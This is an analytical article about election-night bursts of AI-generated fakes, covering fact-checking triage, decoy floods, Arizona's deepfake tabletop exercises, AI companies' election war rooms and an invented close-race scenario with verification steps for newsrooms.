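Triage means giving a full check only to the items where a mistake would matter most. Staff ask whether an item could stop someone voting, put anyone in danger or affect a race call. If a quarter of the 40 items arriving each hour meet that test, ten need a full check. The other 30 stay unpublished without a verdict, but the public loses little because the newsroom would not have used most of them. At three minutes an item, triage takes two hours of staff time every hour and leaves enough time for 16 full checks.

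The table converts these invented figures into staff time for each item that arrives. Ten checkers have 600 minutes to spend every hour.

| Method | Staff time per item | Items an hour that ten checkers can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Group copies, then check each claim | 11 minutes | 55 |
| Triage, then check a quarter | 10.5 minutes | 57 |
| Group copies, then triage the claims | About 5 minutes | 117 |

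In the last row, staff spend two minutes grouping each item. The three in ten that are new claims each take another three minutes to rank, and a quarter of those need the full half-hour check. The newsroom can handle nearly six times as many items this way, but more than half the staff time goes to grouping and ranking, so speeding up those steps would help more than speeding up the checks.

### Decoys

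If checkers always take the most alarming items first, a forger can delay genuine reports by sending alarming fakes. Suppose 30 false reports of gunmen at polling places arrive at the same time as one genuine report. All 31 rank at the top. The eight checkers who are not doing triage can finish 16 in the next hour, so if they can't tell the reports apart, they have a 52% chance of checking the genuine one within the hour. Ranking items by how widely they have spread doesn't solve the problem, because automated accounts can repost a decoy thousands of times.

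In June 2024 CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and the non-profit Reset Tech described a pro-Russian campaign, which they called Operation Overload, that sent fabricated videos and pictures to fact-checkers and newsrooms and asked them to verify the material. The researchers counted about 800 organisations among the targets and concluded that the campaign was partly an attempt to use up their resources. It ran over many months. The same volume sent in one evening would create a much longer queue of material to check.

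Election offices face the same tactic. In an Arizona exercise in 2024, the organisers flooded a fictional county with hundreds of near-identical requests for public records. The players' adviser, a former county elections director, warned that genuine requests could get buried. Dwyer and Herndon (2024) reported for ABC News, in *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway*, that the Department of Homeland Security told state officials the same year that AI could generate fake calls from voters to overwhelm call centres.

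A better response to decoys is to ask one question that covers many of them. If the 31 reports of gunmen name six counties, six calls to the police would cover them all, and a checker who asks "Have you had a shooting at any polling place tonight?" will learn about a real shooting even without opening the report of it. With 31 reports in an hour, most are surely fake, but a forger would want the newsroom to dismiss the genuine one along with them. It also makes sense to have one checker open low-ranked items at random, so that nobody can guarantee that a particular item will go unread.

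### What the exercises tested

Arizona has run the best-documented exercises for AI-generated fakes. These were tabletop exercises, in which people talk and play their way through an invented crisis. The first, in Mesa, near Phoenix, on 15 and 16 December 2023, drew ten teams of eight to ten people from 14 of the state's 15 counties, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024), a Washington Post report. The state had offered the training to all 15 counties, according to Arizona Secretary of State's Office's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop*, which listed the FBI, CISA, OpenAI and Microsoft among those present. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2023* award summary shows that the organisers designed the exercise for election directors, sheriffs' staff, emergency managers,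 IT staff and the people who run county buildings.

Each team ran a fictional county on a budget too small to buy every protection on offer. A team that paid for phishing training escaped the simulated phishing attack but might then be unable to afford a backup communications system. During the game, the teams got voicemails in the cloned voices of state employees, telling them to keep polling places open because of nonexistent court orders. They heard synthetic voters complain that their ballots had not arrived. They also saw a fake post from Secretary of State Adrian Fontes's account, warning that immigration officers would be near polling places.

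People's own judgement of what looked real was the defence that failed most clearly. Fontes appeared to welcome the teams by video, and the real Fontes did not reveal until the end that it was a deepfake made from public images. A second deepfake closed the event, and nobody fell for it because in it Fontes looked forward to watching his son play ice hockey on the frozen lake behind their house in Phoenix. The organisers had included that mistake on purpose, and a real forger would have left it out.

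Participants learned to use code words and to call back when a message seemed wrong. Constance Hargrove, the elections director of Pima County, told staff who doubted an email from her to walk to her office and ask. Some participants also left suspicious of everything. Dana Lewis, the recorder of Pinal County, summed up the second day as "Trust no one". Suspicion makes each check slower. If it raised the average from 30 minutes to 45, ten checkers would finish about 13 items an hour instead of 20. Training that leaves people with more doubts and no quicker way to settle them could therefore make a burst worse.

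On 9 May 2024 Fontes ran a shorter version for journalists, and MacDonald-Evoy (2024) described it from inside one of the teams in *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery*. Reporters from NPR, the New York Times and several Arizona outlets had $30,000 to run "Citrus County", and most protections cost between $3,000 and $10,000. Each day of the six-month preparation period lasted a few seconds, and the organisers kept interrupting with new problems.

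The team received a suspicious email asking for its username and password, then a follow-up voicemail in the voice of a senior official. It phoned the official to check, and the call-back worked. Other defences depended on what the team had bought. It could answer false claims in a Spanish-language WhatsApp channel because it had paid for a crisis team, a purchase MacDonald-Evoy had argued against. It at first ignored the flood of duplicate records requests and only later bought a test to block automated ones. The money ran out two months before Election Day. The team asked for more but learned that it would take a very long time to arrive, so it met the armed poll watchers and fake emails of Election Day with what it already had.

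This is useful evidence for call-backs, but only for one call at a time. The team had a single doubtful voicemail and an official who was free to answer. The exercise did not test what would happen if 15 counties and 30 newsrooms rang the same official within ten minutes. The organisers also didn't compare trained counties with untrained ones, so nobody knows how much the training helped on a real election night.

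Offices also lose the benefit of training when staff leave. MacDonald-Evoy reported that 12 Arizona counties had lost experienced election officials since November 2020, and that median experience in those counties had fallen from ten years to about one. Some of the people who trained in Mesa in 2023 had presumably left by 2026. New officials are also less likely to know their counterparts in other offices, and call-backs work best between people who know each other.

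Arizona's exercises reached few people elsewhere. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, which helped design them, said there was no way to train every official in the country before November 2024, and the organisers planned to publish a guide instead. Federal help then shrank. *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), from the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, lists tabletop exercises among the services that CISA gave states until the Department of Homeland Security paused its election work in February 2025. The department offered help again in July 2026, less than four months before the vote.

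By then many officials were preparing for a different threat, federal intervention in the election. South Carolina's election officials met in Charleston on 11 September 2026 to practise responding to Election Day disruptions, according to Votebeat's *Election officials across the country prepare to fight potential Trump administration intervention* (2026). Such planning routinely covers bomb threats and power cuts, but in 2026 there was a new worry that the federal government might send immigration officers to polling places or try to seize ballots. Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, was preparing court filings with the names left blank.

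Those fears make fake reports of immigration officers near polling places more dangerous. Arizona's 2023 exercise included one such post, invented to keep people at home. In 2026 officials thought officers might actually be there, so a newsroom would have had to check a forged notice rather than assume it was false. Aguilar's method could help here too, since a county can write its denials before Election Day, leaving blanks for the polling place and time, and publish one within a minute of confirming the facts.

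### The companies' war rooms

A war room puts staff from different teams in one place, or on one call, so they can react quickly. Facebook opened a well-known one before the 2018 midterms. In late October 2026, OpenAI launched an Election Operations Center, which it planned to run until officials had counted all the votes, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reported that the center focused on stopping OpenAI's models from behaving unpredictably and stopping people from breaking the company's rules for using them. It covered only one company's products, and newsrooms could not send it 40 videos an hour to check.

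The company's products did contain some defences that would help during a burst. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes three of them:

- ChatGPT turns requests for pictures of election interference, or of scenes that might discourage voting, into cartoons. Someone who asks for a photograph of an endless queue at a polling place gets an illustration.
- ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the AP after polls close, and WPXI reported that it also relies on the AP for race calls. A user who has seen a fake call and asks about it should therefore get the AP's answer.
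- OpenAI puts two kinds of marker in its images, signed metadata and an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot. A public website checks pictures for both.

The website could save a newsroom time, since a positive result takes seconds and shows that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. A negative result is of almost no help, because the forger may have used another company's tool or removed the markers.

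If one company refuses a forger's request, the forger can try another. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' plans in June. Anthropic had a team looking for misuse of its models, which don't make images, audio or video. Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for its AI products, and xAI had no clear election policy. No company's election team can monitor what people make with open-weight models.

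It is hard to tell whether the war rooms achieved anything. In *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, Newton (2026) asked on election night whether the "old playbook" was working. Fact-checkers found hardly any AI fakes from the hours after polls closed. The companies may have blocked them, a lopsided election may have given people little reason to make them, or good ones may have gone unnoticed. Knowing how many requests each company refused that evening would help separate the first explanation from the second, but not from the third.

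### A close state with a late count

The midterms did not test all these defences at once, so this section uses an invented election night. A state's polls close at 8 p.m., and its Senate race will decide control of the chamber. By 9:30 p.m. the leader is 20,000 votes ahead with 250,000 mail ballots outstanding, so the trailing candidate needs more than 54% of them to win. Many of those ballots are in one county, whose clerk has one phone line for the press. A forger has prepared several fakes, and a real fault also occurs.

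In the table, "observed" means something similar happened in a real election or news event, "tested" means people tried it in an exercise, and "inferred" means the verdict follows from how the defence works.

| Pressure | What holds | What fails | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:20 p.m. A false report of a shooting at a polling place | A call to the police and the county (inferred) | A fact-check that appears after voting ends (observed) | Publish whether the polling place is open and where else people can vote |
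| 9:50 p.m. A fake clip of a network calling the race | The AP's rule of ignoring other calls (observed) | Viewers and candidates who see only the clip (observed in 2000, with real but wrong calls) | Check the feed, phone the network, report that the AP has not called the race |
| 10:05 p.m. A forged concession statement | A recording of the candidate speaking (observed); confirmation by both campaigns (inferred) | An editor's sense that a concession fits the call (inferred) | Hold it and phone both campaigns |
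| 10:20 p.m. A cloned voice of the deputy clerk with a false ballot figure | A call back to a listed number (tested) | A busy line (inferred) | Hang up, dial the listed number, then try the state office; keep the old estimate until someone confirms a new one |
| 10:45 p.m. A genuine video of a ballot scanner failing, which a campaign calls AI-generated | Another recording from a different position (observed) | Detector scores and missing credentials (inferred) | Get the original file, find a second witness and ask the county about the fault |

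**The false emergency** is the only pressure that could keep people from voting. Arizona's exercises included an AI-generated headline claiming that there had been shootings at polling places and that officials had moved the vote to the next day. Police and election officials have to take a threat seriously until they can rule it out, so a hoax can cause a real disruption. On 3 November 2026 a bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at an Ohio polling place. If the same thing happened in this state, reporters would have genuine footage of an evacuation, and viewers could take it as proof of a false report of a shooting. The newsroom should report the closure and the new location, and leave out the cause until the police confirm one.

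A fake race call can't change the AP's decision, because the AP ignores other organisations' calls. In 2000 it did not follow the networks when they called Florida for George W. Bush. It is harder to tell the public that there is no winner yet. An editor can answer the fake without repeating it by writing "The AP had not called this race at 9:55 p.m." and updating the time every few minutes. Once a race has been called, people can compare a fake with the real call, but a close race with a late count may not be called for days.

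A forged concession is more believable after a fake clip of a network calling the race. An editor might give a concession a 10% chance of being genuine while the race is uncalled, but a 70% chance after a network has called it. A forger who fakes both the call and the concession gets the higher figure. The two fakes look like separate evidence even though the same person made them. An editor who ignores plausibility and requires a recording, or confirmation from both campaigns, would make the same decision whether or not a network seemed to have called the race.

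**The impersonated official** says only 50,000 ballots are left. If a decision desk believed it, the share of remaining ballots the trailing candidate needs would appear to rise from 54% to 70%, and the race could look safe to call. The Arizona journalists exposed a similar trick with a single phone call, but on this night the deputy clerk's real line is busy because other newsrooms are calling too. The research team's estimate of the outstanding vote is therefore the best figure available, and the desk should not make any race call that depends on the impersonator's number.

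A burst does the most damage to the genuine video. By 10:45 p.m. the newsroom has spent an hour exposing fakes from this state, so when a campaign calls the scanner video AI-generated, many people will readily believe it. Matching software may also group it with the forger's videos of the same county. Other people's pictures settled the argument over Kamala Harris's crowd in Detroit, but a counting room late at night may hold only a few people and one phone camera. Even if nobody can authenticate the video, the county can still confirm the scanner fault, as officials in Westchester did when their scanners failed.

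The clerk's phone is the bottleneck in this scenario. If 15 newsrooms each make two five-minute calls that hour, one about the ballot figure and one about the scanner, they need 150 minutes of the clerk's time. Extra checkers would make this worse by adding calls. If the newsrooms chose one of them to ask both questions and share the answers, the clerk would spend ten minutes on the phone. Posting two short notices on the county's website would take about four minutes. Neither arrangement has been tested in a real burst, so both conclusions are inferred.

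### The weakest links

Defences that depend on a small office are the first to fail in this scenario. The newsroom's own rules hold up best because editors can apply them without outside help. An editor can refuse to publish a concession at 10:05 p.m. even if nobody answers the phone.

**Small counties** have the fewest people to answer. In *Day Late and a Dollar Short*, the Arizona Secretary of State's Office wrote that large urban counties may have their own cybersecurity staff, while small rural ones depend more on the state, their neighbours and federal experts. During the 2024 election, CISA helped Arizona coordinate information about bomb threats at polling places. The clerk in the scenario would want that kind of help at 7:20 p.m. The state's own systems are fragile too. Some critical ones depend on a single contractor, and by August 2026 the legislature had not funded a proposal that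 included $3 million to modernise several systems, including the one that reports election-night results. The office wrote the report to ask for money, so it had reason to stress the dangers, but the budget requests it lists are on the record. If the state's results page failed during a burst, newsrooms would lose the quickest way to check a false total.

States could relieve the smallest offices by lending them a press spokesperson. The clerk would tell this one person at the state office what was happening, and the spokesperson would answer everyone else. The spokesperson would need a way to reach the clerk directly, without calling the same busy line.

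**Local newsrooms** check fakes and are also targeted by them. The fake clips from Cleveland and Maine imitated the look of real local stations. Ahmed reported that Iranian operatives also got invented stories past editors at small and medium-sized outlets. On the figures used earlier, a newsroom with two checkers could handle four items an hour if it checked everything and about 23 if it grouped and triaged them. A burst that a national newsroom could handle would overwhelm a newsroom of that size.

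Losing a local newsroom would also deprive national newsrooms of local knowledge. A reporter who has covered the same counting centre for years can quickly spot a wrong room, uniform or name, and probably knows someone else to call when the clerk is busy. This is partly why PolitiFact's partnerships with local outlets in nine states are useful, provided the local reporter is still on duty at 11 p.m.

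People who never see a correction are the hardest to help, and a burst makes the problem worse. Suppose each correction reaches 30% of the people who saw the fake, and someone has seen five different fakes. If the chances are independent, that person has about a 17% chance of seeing none of the five corrections and about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing them all. In practice, someone who doesn't follow the news will tend to miss every correction, so the share who see none is probably higher.

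Publishing 30 separate corrections in an evening would make them harder to find. A single page that lists what officials have confirmed, and when, is easier to find and covers fakes that the newsroom hasn't got to yet, but it reaches only people who look for it. In the Anchorage Daily News, Fontes acknowledged that fakes could flourish in private chatrooms and messaging apps that officials can't enter. A voter in one of those groups may receive all five fakes and no corrections, and neither the county nor the newsroom would know.
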